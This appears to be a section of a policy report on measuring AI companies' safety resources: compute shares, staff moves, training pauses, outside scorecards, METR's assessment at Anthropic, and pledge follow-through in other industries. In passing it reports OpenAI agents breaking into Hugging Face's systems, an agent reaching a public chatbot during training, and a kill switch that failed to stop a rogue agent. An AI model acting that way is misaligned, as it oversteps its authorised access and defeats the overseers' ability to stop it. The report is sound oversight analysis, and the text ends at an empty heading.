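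Monitoring alone could therefore account for a shift of 5–10%, and alignment researchers might have received hardly any of the compute. Altman mentioned both uses, so some probably did go to research. The split matters because monitoring is useful for catching an agent that tries to break into another company's systems, but it doesn't show how to build an agent that wouldn't try. OpenAI now counts safety efforts across the whole company towards its 2023 promise, so it could count the monitoring as well.

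A reorganisation has also made OpenAI's safety staff harder to count. In the summer of 2026 the company put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese, with the new title of vice president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. The merger may help safety researchers if it gives them a say in how the company trains its models. But a manager can now move someone from safety to capability work without transferring them between departments, and a count based on the organisation chart would miss the move.

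### Money from the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation pledged $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience, which includes protection against some AI risks. Readers can easily mistake the foundation's grants for OpenAI's own safety spending, because the names are almost the same and the same people sit on both boards.

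The foundation's grants for outside research on AI risks come from its own wealth and don't move any of OpenAI's chips or employees to safety work. Dividing the grants by the company's compute budget therefore gives a ratio with no clear meaning. If the foundation gave $500 million to outside safety research in a year when the company spent $50 billion on compute, someone could claim that OpenAI had devoted an extra 1% to safety, even if the company had halved its own safety compute.

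Outside researchers may do excellent work, including work the company wouldn't do, but they can't study unreleased models without the company's permission or delay a launch. A generous foundation could even weaken the case for safety spending inside the company, if managers came to think of safety research as something the foundation pays for. The $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project counts as company safety spending because OpenAI announced it as a grant from the company, but it didn't change how the company used its chips either.

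### Staff that Anthropic moved

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that dozens of technical staff had been moved towards safety work, as had more than 100 others. These are among the largest staff moves for which a developer has given a number, and they differ from creating a new safety team because the people came from other work.

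The August move took people from product work rather than capability research. If Halperin was right about what organisations protect, a developer that wanted more safety work without giving up its core activity would make the same choice. If the technical staff in Amodei's essay had come from the teams that train new models, that would be more surprising and better evidence of a change in priorities.

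How many of the 150 engineers now work on safety depends on the definition. Security work that protects models from theft counts as safety in this report, but privacy work mostly protects customers' data, and reliability work is dual-purpose. If the engineers were split evenly among the three fields, about 50 went to security, and most of the rest might have done similar work at any software company. The headline number could therefore overstate the gain in safety staff even if nobody relabelled anything.

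Adding the August and November figures together could count some people twice. The totals also don't show how long the moves will last. If the 150 Anthropic engineers return to product work after two months, as Microsoft's programmers did in 2002, they will have contributed 25 person-years. A permanent team of five would contribute the same amount in five years, and would still be in place when the next model arrived.

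The most exact staff figure for OpenAI concerns a much smaller group, the seven-person Mission Alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that all seven moved to other teams when it closed. They had been promoting OpenAI's mission, so the closure took few people, if any, away from technical safety research. Altman later described researchers moving to alignment and monitoring. That shift would be larger than the closure if even ten people moved, but OpenAI has not given a number, so the two can't be compared.

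### Delays and pauses in training

Of their resources, developers seem most reluctant to give up schedule time, but both companies gave up some in 2026. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on models it intended to deploy. It used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.

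OpenAI paused again in late September, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It later wrote that this hurt its competitive position, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A few days after suspending this work, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The pauses are stronger evidence that OpenAI was willing to interrupt its core work, at least briefly, because they held back the research behind future products rather than a single product.

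Anthropic reported in Amodei's November essay that it had delayed pretraining new frontier models by at least six weeks and that it now waits 14 days before letting a new model help with capability research.

How far a delay sets a company back depends partly on how fast the company is moving. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks in late 2026 produce about as much progress as twelve weeks did the year before. But a company whose compute grows fourfold a year has about 17% more compute after six weeks. The delayed model can start with more chips and with whatever the researchers learned while they waited, so it may end up less than six weeks behind.

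The 14-day wait sets capability research back by less than 14 days. If a new model makes capability researchers 20% faster, they need 14 days without it to do what would have taken 11.7 days with it, a loss of 2.3 days. If the model doubles their speed, they lose seven days. The loss therefore grows as AI takes over more of the research, which is also when Anthropic's managers will be most tempted to shorten the wait. If safety researchers can use the model during the wait, they get a two-week head start on studying it.

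A pause in training doesn't by itself move resources to safety. The freed chips can run safety experiments, but they can also serve customers, sit idle or test ideas for the next model, which is still capability research. Altman's statement suggests that at least some of OpenAI's compute went to safety during its August pause. Measuring how much would require the compute logs for the weeks before, during and after the pause.

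### Promise, incident or pressure

The order of events suggests that incidents mattered more than earlier promises, at least at OpenAI. Its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and it slowed down in August. Altman denied that one incident explained the decision, saying that OpenAI's most powerful models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" while advancing faster than expected. OpenAI's announcement said that risks grow as models become more capable and that it "wanted to take the time necessary" to meet its standards. The pause partly kept an earlier commitment if those standards existed before the summer, but not if OpenAI wrote them after the break-in.

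According to InfoCom, TechCrunch linked the later pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. This fits Robinson's complaint that OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they emerge. Another of his examples is an AI "kill switch" that failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

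A company whose agents attack other businesses has ordinary commercial and legal reasons to stop and fix them, and almost any developer would have paused something, so OpenAI's safety commitments probably made little difference here. The 2023 compute promise seems to have had even less influence. Under its longest interpretation, the promise still had almost a year to run in August 2026, but Altman described a recent decision as giving safety a significant amount of compute, which implies that safety had not already been receiving it.

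Anthropic's delay is harder to explain. In August the company saw no need to pause, according to Constantin. By the end of November it was delaying its next training runs by at least six weeks, a decision it said was independent of any security incidents. Between those dates, an employee, Jacob Coxon, publicly resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and the company filed to go public.

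Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause, so no commitment required the delay. Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did, and the delay is evidence against that reading.

Amodei's public call may still have made the delay more likely, because once he had said that the frontier was moving too fast, employees and journalists could ask why his own company was starting its next training run on schedule. Pressure from staff could have had the same effect without the essay, and so could a technical problem that meant the company would lose little by waiting. The public announcements can't distinguish between these explanations, but internal messages from October and November might.

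### Why the companies' figures need outside checks

Anthropic's 6% figure is not unreliable just because Anthropic published it. A company that wanted to impress the public could have chosen a looser rule for counting dual-purpose work and reported a higher number. The figure is also lower than many people would expect from a developer known for safety, which makes deliberate inflation less likely. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and a low figure could reassure some investors, because it means that 94% of research compute went to other things.

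The reports of delays and pauses have a different bias. OpenAI described the competitive disadvantage from its pause in a post proposing common safety standards, published a few hours after Amodei called for legislation on the pace of AI development. Both companies were asking for rules that would also bind their competitors. A developer seeking such rules benefits from appearing to have made a sacrifice that others avoided, so it has a reason to overstate its losses.

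The same post shows that outsiders may be unable to check much about a published number. OpenAI released figures on its models' improvement in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and proposed using perplexity to set limits. According to InfoCom, the values come from OpenAI's internal code, so nobody else can verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Safety shares are also hard to compare, because two companies could both report 6% when only one of them counts monitoring.

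Even a company that invites outsiders in may limit what they can publish. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that the company had redacted a lot of METR's report and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially valuable and would help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable defence for withholding the details of a training method, but a weaker one for withholding the share of resources spent on safety, since a rival learns little about how to build a model from knowing that 6% of the research compute went to safety. Lifland proposes audited reports, which could let someone confirm such a figure without the company having to publish the rest.

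Only the company decides which week to report. Suppose the safety share varies between 4% and 9% over a quarter, depending on whether a big training run is under way. A company that measures every week and publishes one week's figure can truthfully report anything in that range. Anthropic may have picked its week for convenience, and it has said it will publish these measures regularly. If it fixed the weeks in advance or reported a quarterly average, readers wouldn't have to wonder whether it had picked a week for its result.

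All of these figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they can't be used to estimate what Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI spend. A developer that publishes nothing may give safety a larger share than one that reports 6%, or a much smaller one, so ranking the companies by what they announce would favor those that announce the most.

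## What outside scorecards, publication counts and visiting evaluators show

Outsiders who don't want to rely on a company's own figures have graded its published documents and counted its papers and staff. In 2026 one group also spent eleven weeks examining records inside Anthropic. Anyone can grade published documents without the company's permission, but they are only indirect evidence about its budget. The visit gave much more direct evidence, though the company decided what the visitors could see and publish.

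### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023 the US government obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, on matters such as testing, security and research into risks to society. Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies. A company earned a point for each item that its public documents showed it had met. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and news reports, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

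The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 items, and Apple came last with 13%, or four items. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models. These are big companies that can afford staff to write such documents, so part of their lead may come from publishing more.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The average was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, and the other five averaged about 54%. Good security is expensive, so the zeros could reflect underspending, but companies also have good reasons not to describe their defences in public, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Meta, one of the 11, had little to protect because it was giving away the weights of its main models at the time.

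Only two of the 30 items come close to measuring resources: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, and whether it advances AI safety research. Neither depends on the amount of resources, so a company could earn both points with a description of its team and a few papers, and keep them after dismissing half the team. Some other items cost money to satisfy, such as paying outsiders who find flaws or watching for insider threats, but a small programme earns the same point as a large one. Several more, such as reporting a model's limitations, require only a page of text.

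OpenAI ranked first. The Superalignment team's compute shortfall and the closure of two safety teams in 2024 couldn't lower its score, because the scoring rules excluded press reports and no item covered team size.

A high score is also weak evidence that a commitment changed what a company did, since many of these companies tested their models before they promised to. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment six months after making it, partly to clarify whether they did anything they wouldn't have done anyway.

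### The AI Safety Index and the Seoul commitments

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, publishes a broader scorecard about twice a year. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies from A+ to F, using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered this evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey of the companies.

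| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Previous grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | – | F |

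Most of the indicators that relate to resources are in the last column, "Existential safety", which covers a company's technical safety research, its support for outside researchers, its monitoring of its own systems, and its strategy for keeping very capable AI under control. In other columns, the reviewers considered whether companies run human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous. These trials take money and months of work. The survey included nine questions about safety practices, frameworks and teams.

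Reviewers chose their own weights and gave one grade for each area, so the grades don't show the effect of any single indicator. A company could double its safety research, publish a worse strategy and keep its D+. The reviewers' clearest judgement about staffing was that they saw "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. But xAI hadn't answered the survey, so it may have had safety staff whom outsiders couldn't see.

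The institute also organised an October 2025 statement against racing to build superintelligence, and one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement. Another is whether the company took part in the institute's survey. The seven reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so the averages hide any disagreement between them. Small changes in grades between editions are hard to interpret because the indicators can change as well. OpenAI slipped from C+ to C after the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

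Scorecards are much better at detecting changes in what companies promise. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had built a replacement. Journalists had closely covered the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI, so someone who followed only the news might have thought that no other company had retreated. The finding isn't evidence that any safety budget fell, though.

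At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made another promise, to publish frontier safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Four more companies later promised to publish frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review from late 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories. Z.ai, which had signed as Zhipu, still had none when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. The institute's reviewers recommended that Mistral, another signatory, publish a full framework.

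In the Seoul text, the signatories agreed to assign "sufficient resources" to carrying out their commitments. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework, but not whether its resources are sufficient, because the signatories never defined "sufficient" and don't publish the amounts.

### Counting papers and people

Companies need researchers and chips to produce safety papers, so counting papers comes closer to measuring resources than checking for policies does. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) made such a count in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They found 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Because they expected some research to stay secret, they also considered which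 topics the companies had commercial reasons to study. They concluded that some neglected topics, such as the safety of many AI systems interacting, would probably stay neglected unless governments or charities funded them.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied a much broader sample in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They classed 1,178 of 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, about 12%, as safety or reliability research. They found that company researchers were concentrating more on alignment and on testing models before release, and less on problems in products already in use, such as bias. This shift in safety topics could happen whether total safety resources rose, fell or stayed the same.

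The 80 papers work out at about ten per company per year, few enough that chance alone can produce a worrying drop. If a company averages ten safety papers a year and the count varies at random, it will publish five or fewer about one year in 15 without having cut anything. Counting reliability papers as well would make the count less erratic, but it would also include dual-purpose work that the company might have done for its customers.

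Publications can fall while safety work grows. A company that moves researchers from theory to building misuse classifiers will publish less, because a detailed paper on a classifier would help people get around it. Some findings now appear in the safety reports that accompany new models, so a count of academic papers misses them. As competition increases, managers may also choose not to publish safety methods that make products more reliable.

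Publication counts can also overstate the resources a company gives to safety. A paper that appears this spring probably describes experiments from last year, so a team can lose its chips and continue to publish finished work for months. Researchers can split one project into three papers, or put their names on work that outside grant holders mostly did. If AI assistance doubles the number of papers each researcher can write, a company could halve its safety staff with no change in the count.

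Estimates of staff numbers, such as Kokotajlo's for OpenAI, are scarcer than counts of papers. Google DeepMind's safety leaders wrote in an August 2024 post that their AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39% the previous year and by another 37% so far that year, a combined increase of about 90%. The post gave neither the team's size nor the growth of the rest of the company, so the team may not have grown relative to capability research.

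Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis*, estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022. His total covers universities and nonprofits as well as companies, so it doesn't change when a safety researcher leaves OpenAI for an independent institute.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's evaluators saw records that no scorecard uses for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

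The evaluators wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and whether AI was the cause. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces their list of what they could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents over time, and about 15 interviews with important staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and some topics were off limits in the interviews.

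METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, whose results a program or another model can grade. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index combining scores from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

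That interval doesn't include the uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable analysis choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its rivals may tune their models more closely to the tests. Members of the METR team also disagreed, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

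METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. Its best guess was that about 80% came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to people. In informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

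Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR wrote that the public must rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

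Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that METR had been completely free to form them. He promised that the company would report on the speed of its progress and introduce new safety and security measures, according to ETV Bharat. His agreement makes it less likely that METR misread the data, but nobody outside the two groups can see all the evidence they saw.

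### The public version and the private one

Inside access was most useful for comparing Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model crosses it when progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that by that point Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development.

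The threshold therefore affects resources. While Anthropic judges that it hasn't reached the line, it can still put off some expensive safeguards.

In August Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of the same report was only just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

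METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. Three days before METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that none of its current models had crossed the threshold.

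The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, so it would be unfair to call the public version false. But the company that must pay for the safeguards also decides when it has reached the threshold. The uncertainty in its private report would have shown readers how close that decision was, which no scorecard based on public documents could have revealed.

### What a doubled pace means for safety resources

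METR's estimate that the pace had doubled covers roughly a year of progress, most of it before Amodei published his essay calling for the industry to slow down on 12 September. Only the last seven weeks of METR's visit came after the essay. The newest of the unreleased models that METR examined finished training in September or October, so Anthropic had probably started work on it before the essay appeared. These dates don't support the idea, suggested by some headlines, that the company ignored its own chief executive. The six-week delay that Anthropic reported in November is better evidence of how it responded to his call.

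The faster pace also doesn't show that Anthropic took chips away from safety. In Gan's model, the speed of capability research depends on the square root of its compute. If safety's share of research compute had fallen over the year from 20% to the 6% that Anthropic measured in July, capability research's share would have risen from 80% to 94%, making that research about 8% faster. By that model, doubling the pace with chips alone would have required four times as many, so even a severe cut to safety would explain very little of what METR found.

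Doubling the pace of capability progress does reduce how much protection a fixed amount of safety work provides. If a developer has 100 safety researchers and its models take 12 months to reach the next level of capability, the team has 100 person-years to prepare for that level. If the step takes six months, the team has 50. The developer would then need 200 researchers to do the same amount of work per step, or about 133 if AI makes each one 1.5 times as productive.

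Whether AI helps safety research as much as capability research is an open question. METR measured progress on tasks that are easy to grade, and AI can probably help most with research where progress is equally easy to measure. Progress is harder to measure in research on whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested. Some safety work also can't go faster with more staff. For example, a developer has to wait three months to see how people misuse a model during its first three months on the market.

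The Anthropic team might have increased safety resources enough to make up for all this. METR's public findings don't settle whether it did, because METR set out to measure capability progress and its causes. METR's staff saw headcount and compute data that could have helped answer the question, but they did not publish what share went to safety.

### If a developer quietly halved its safety compute

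Suppose the laboratory from the earlier example, which has 800 units of research compute and allocates 40 of them to safety, moves 20 of those 40 to capability research without telling anyone. It keeps its safety staff, framework and public statements.

| Method | What outsiders might see | Earliest likely sign | What could hide the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Nothing, unless staff speak out or a survey answer changes | The next edition | The documents stay the same |
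| Publication count | Fewer experimental papers | A year or more | Finished work, AI assistance and chance |
| Headcount | Nothing at first, then perhaps resignations | Several months | People stay in post without chips |
| Visiting evaluators | Fewer chip-hours for safety jobs | During the visit | A narrow remit, relabelling or redaction |

Wang and colleagues' scoring would miss the cut, because a safety team with 20 units satisfies the same items as one with 40. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers have more room for judgement and can use press reports. They might lower a grade if a frustrated researcher talked to a journalist, but they would only be recording a cut that the researcher had detected.

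A publication count might eventually show that safety researchers have lost computing power, but researchers who lose half their chips don't necessarily write half as many papers. They may switch to theory or to experiments on smaller models. An outsider would see the kind of paper change before the number clearly fell, and could easily mistake this for a change in the researchers' interests.

Evaluators with access to compute logs could find the cut in an afternoon if they were looking for it. Measuring the pace of progress, as METR did at Anthropic, wouldn't reveal it. An extra 20 units would take capability research from 760 to 780, making it only 1.3% faster under the square-root assumption, and METR couldn't distinguish a 30% speed-up from a tripling with any confidence. The evaluators would need authority to examine safety resources, and a fixed definition of safety so that the laboratory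 couldn't make up the difference by relabelling reliability work as safety work.

Evaluators would also need permission to disclose what they found. Terms differ even between visits to the same company. When METR staff reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report, the company could veto publication, although it removed nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Under the terms of the longer assessment, the evaluators could have written that they had reached a conclusion about safety resources and that the company had redacted the evidence. Readers would then know that the evidence existed, but the redaction wouldn't show whether it was unfavorable, because a company that treats all its compute figures as secret would redact flattering ones too.

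What evaluators can detect depends as much on when they visit as on what they are allowed to see. If the laboratory made its cut in January and the evaluators arrived in August with permission to see only current records, they would find a stable 20 units and no sign that there had been 40. To detect the cut, they would need logs from before it or an earlier published figure, and most developers have never published such a figure.

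## Studies of stated commitments and spending in other industries

In some industries, outsiders can see where the money goes. Central banks keep registers of loans, mutual funds publish their holdings, and US companies must report when they buy back their own shares. Researchers have used these records to compare pledges with what the organizations then did, which nobody outside an AI developer can yet do for safety. Most found that the pledge changed little. The exceptions matter at least as much here, because they give some idea of what makes a pledge change where resources go.

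### Share buybacks

When a company announces a share buyback, its board authorises managers to buy the company's own shares. The plan gives a number of shares but no date, so managers can buy all of them, some or none. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied 412 large and medium-sized US companies, which adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990. In the five years after adoption, companies bought an average of 9% of the shares available under their plans each year. At that rate, a company would buy 38% of the authorised shares in five years if the 9% applied to what remained each year, or 45% if it applied to the original number.

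Westphal and Zajac compared companies that had all made the same kind of announcement to find out why some followed through more than others. Companies whose chief executive had more power over the board bought less. So did companies whose directors also sat on the boards of other companies that had not carried out their plans, perhaps because the directors had seen there that nobody objected. These effects were statistically significant but small. Raising the chief executive's power by about one standard deviation lowered annual purchases from 9% to 8.6%.

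Stephens and Weisbach (1998), in *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs*, got a much higher figure for roughly the same period. They estimated that companies bought 74–82% of the promised shares within three years, based on 450 buybacks announced between 1981 and 1990. Companies did not then have to publish regular figures for their purchases, so both teams worked from imperfect data. Estimates of delivery range from under half to about four-fifths, even for a pledge to buy a stated number of identical shares.

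In 2004 the US securities regulator began to require companies to report their share buybacks every quarter. The legal scholar Michael Simkovic spent 20 months tracking 365 buybacks announced that year, and compared the results with those of two studies from before the rule. According to the investment research site CXO Advisory, he found that companies carried out substantially more of their announced buybacks than in the earlier studies.

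Share buybacks are the clearest case here of pledges that changed spending, and they differ from the other cases in several ways. The pledge named a quantity, a manager could fulfil it with one call to a broker, and investors could read the running total every three months. Executives also tend to own shares, so they often gain from the buybacks they carry out, whereas a research leader who gives up chips for safety work usually doesn't. However, Simkovic compared different years, not similar companies with and without the reporting rule, and buybacks may simply have been more attractive after 2004.

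### Pledges without a number

In August 2019, the chief executives of 181 companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of heads of large US companies. They committed to deliver value to all their stakeholders, including employees, communities and shareholders, but named no amounts or deadline. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compared 141 publicly traded signatories with 3,961 other companies, weighted to resemble the signatories in size, profitability and other respects.

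Raghunandan and Rajgopal measured conduct rather than spending, mainly by counting penalties for breaking federal law. Across 2018 and 2020, signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than their weighted peers to have at least one violation in a year. The gap did not narrow after the companies signed. One or two years may be too short for a large company to change. The pandemic also made 2020 unusual, though the result was the same with 2017 and 2021 included.

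Dammann and Lawrence (2024) viewed the same signatories more favorably. They found that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The signatories also had better ESG scores, which are commercial ratings of a company's environmental, social and governance record. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found higher scores too, but think such ratings mostly reward companies for publishing a lot. Leaving Russia is better evidence because it can be expensive, but the finding shows only that signing predicted the decision to leave, not that it caused it.

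Fund managers make a similar promise when they sign the Principles for Responsible Investment, a UN-backed initiative that asks them to take environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues into account. *Analyzing Active Managers' Commitment to ESG* (Kim and Yoon, 2021) examined 448 actively managed US funds from 86 firms between 2008 and 2018. It compared the six quarters after signing with the period before, and signatories with similar funds that hadn't signed.

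Signing increased inflows from investors by 4.9% of a fund's assets per quarter, which would make a fund about a third larger after six quarters than it would otherwise have been. But the average ESG score of the shares the funds held did not improve. It fell by 0.04 points on one rating agency's ten-point scale, too little to distinguish from chance. The funds may have pressed companies for changes in private, which Kim and Yoon couldn't observe.

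Only quantitative funds, which Kim and Yoon identified by their large number of holdings, improved by buying more shares with high ESG scores. Kim and Yoon argue that a fund that picks shares by formula can easily add an ESG score to it, while a manager who picks them by judgement has to change many separate decisions. An AI developer that allocates chips by a written rule might similarly find it easier to keep a compute pledge than one that debates each request.

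### Banks with targets and dates

Banks have made much more precise climate pledges, so vagueness can't explain every failure. By 2024, more than 138 banks, with over 40% of the world's banking assets, had joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Each had 18 months from joining to set targets for 2030 or sooner and to name the industries those targets covered. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) tests whether members in the euro area changed their lending after joining. It uses the European Central Bank's register of company loans, which starts in September 2018 and covers borrowers owing a bank more than €25,000.

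The Japan Times (2024) reports that banks that made commitments have reduced their lending to the industries they targeted by 20% since 2018. Banks that made no commitment reduced theirs by the same amount, so the commitments had about zero additional effect. Looking only at the committed banks would have made the whole reduction seem to result from their commitments.

Sastry and her colleagues measured how lending to targeted industries changed relative to lending to other industries at banks that had made commitments, then subtracted the same difference at banks that hadn't. In some versions they compared loans from both kinds of bank to the same company at the same time, so that they wouldn't attribute a drop in lending to a bank's restraint when the company needed less credit. Their 95% confidence interval ruled out any effect larger than 2.6%.

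A bank might instead keep lending to polluters and push them to clean up, so Sastry and colleagues also checked the borrowers. Companies that depended on committed banks were no more likely to set climate targets, and their verified emissions did not fall significantly. The committed banks did not expand their financing of renewable power faster than other banks, though their ESG ratings improved after they joined.

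One remaining objection is that many of the targets ran to 2030, so banks could have been planning to act later. Members voted to close the alliance in October 2025, after several large American banks had left. Another objection is that if the alliance put pressure on every bank, including those that stayed out, comparing members with non-members would miss that effect.

*Walking the Talk?*, which surveyed 644 chief executives and heads of credit at banks in 33 low- and middle-income countries, reports a more favourable result. Banks that had signed international climate initiatives had greener management and lending practices than banks that hadn't, and a linked survey of 4,719 companies showed that the signatories' borrowers were more likely to make green investments. The researchers interpret this as a sign that signatories cared about the environment, not that signing changed them. They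 also found that environmentally minded companies sought out such banks nearby.

Both bank studies could be right, since organisations that make a pledge may already behave differently from those that don't, even if the pledge changes nothing. The same may be true of AI developers. If Anthropic spent a larger share on safety than a rival that had promised nothing, the reason could be its founders' priorities rather than its commitments.

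Policies on coal may have had more effect, though the evidence is mixed. Sastry and colleagues cite two studies in which banks withdrew from coal mining and a third that found no withdrawal from companies that remove mountaintops to reach coal.

### Oil companies and their core business

Oil companies' pledges are the closest parallel to a promise to slow capability research, because keeping them in full would shrink the companies' main business. *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (Li, Trencher and Asuka, 2022) compared the four companies' annual reports from 2009 to 2020 with their strategies and investments. Words such as "transition" and "low-carbon" appeared much more often over time, especially at BP and Shell, and the companies' strategies increasingly mentioned clean energy, though mostly as pledges. Spending on clean energy was insignificant. According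 to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data from companies, it made up about 0.2% of capital spending at Chevron and ExxonMobil between 2010 and 2018, 1.3% at Shell and 2.3% at BP.

The study covers four companies and has no comparison group, so it can't show what they would have spent if they had said nothing. Its spending data also end earlier than its data on what the companies said. Gregory Trencher, a co-author, explained in a Kyoto University summary (2022) that the companies didn't publish their clean-energy investment, that he could get no outside data after 2018, and that each company defined such investment in its own way.

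BP's later promise was much easier to check because it included numerical targets, but BP still retreated from it. In 2020 the company said it would cut its oil and gas output by 40% by 2030 and raise low-carbon investment tenfold, to about $5 billion a year. It reduced the output target to 25% in 2023 and abandoned it in 2025, when it also cut its planned spending on the energy transition to less than $2 billion a year.

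### What seems to predict follow-through

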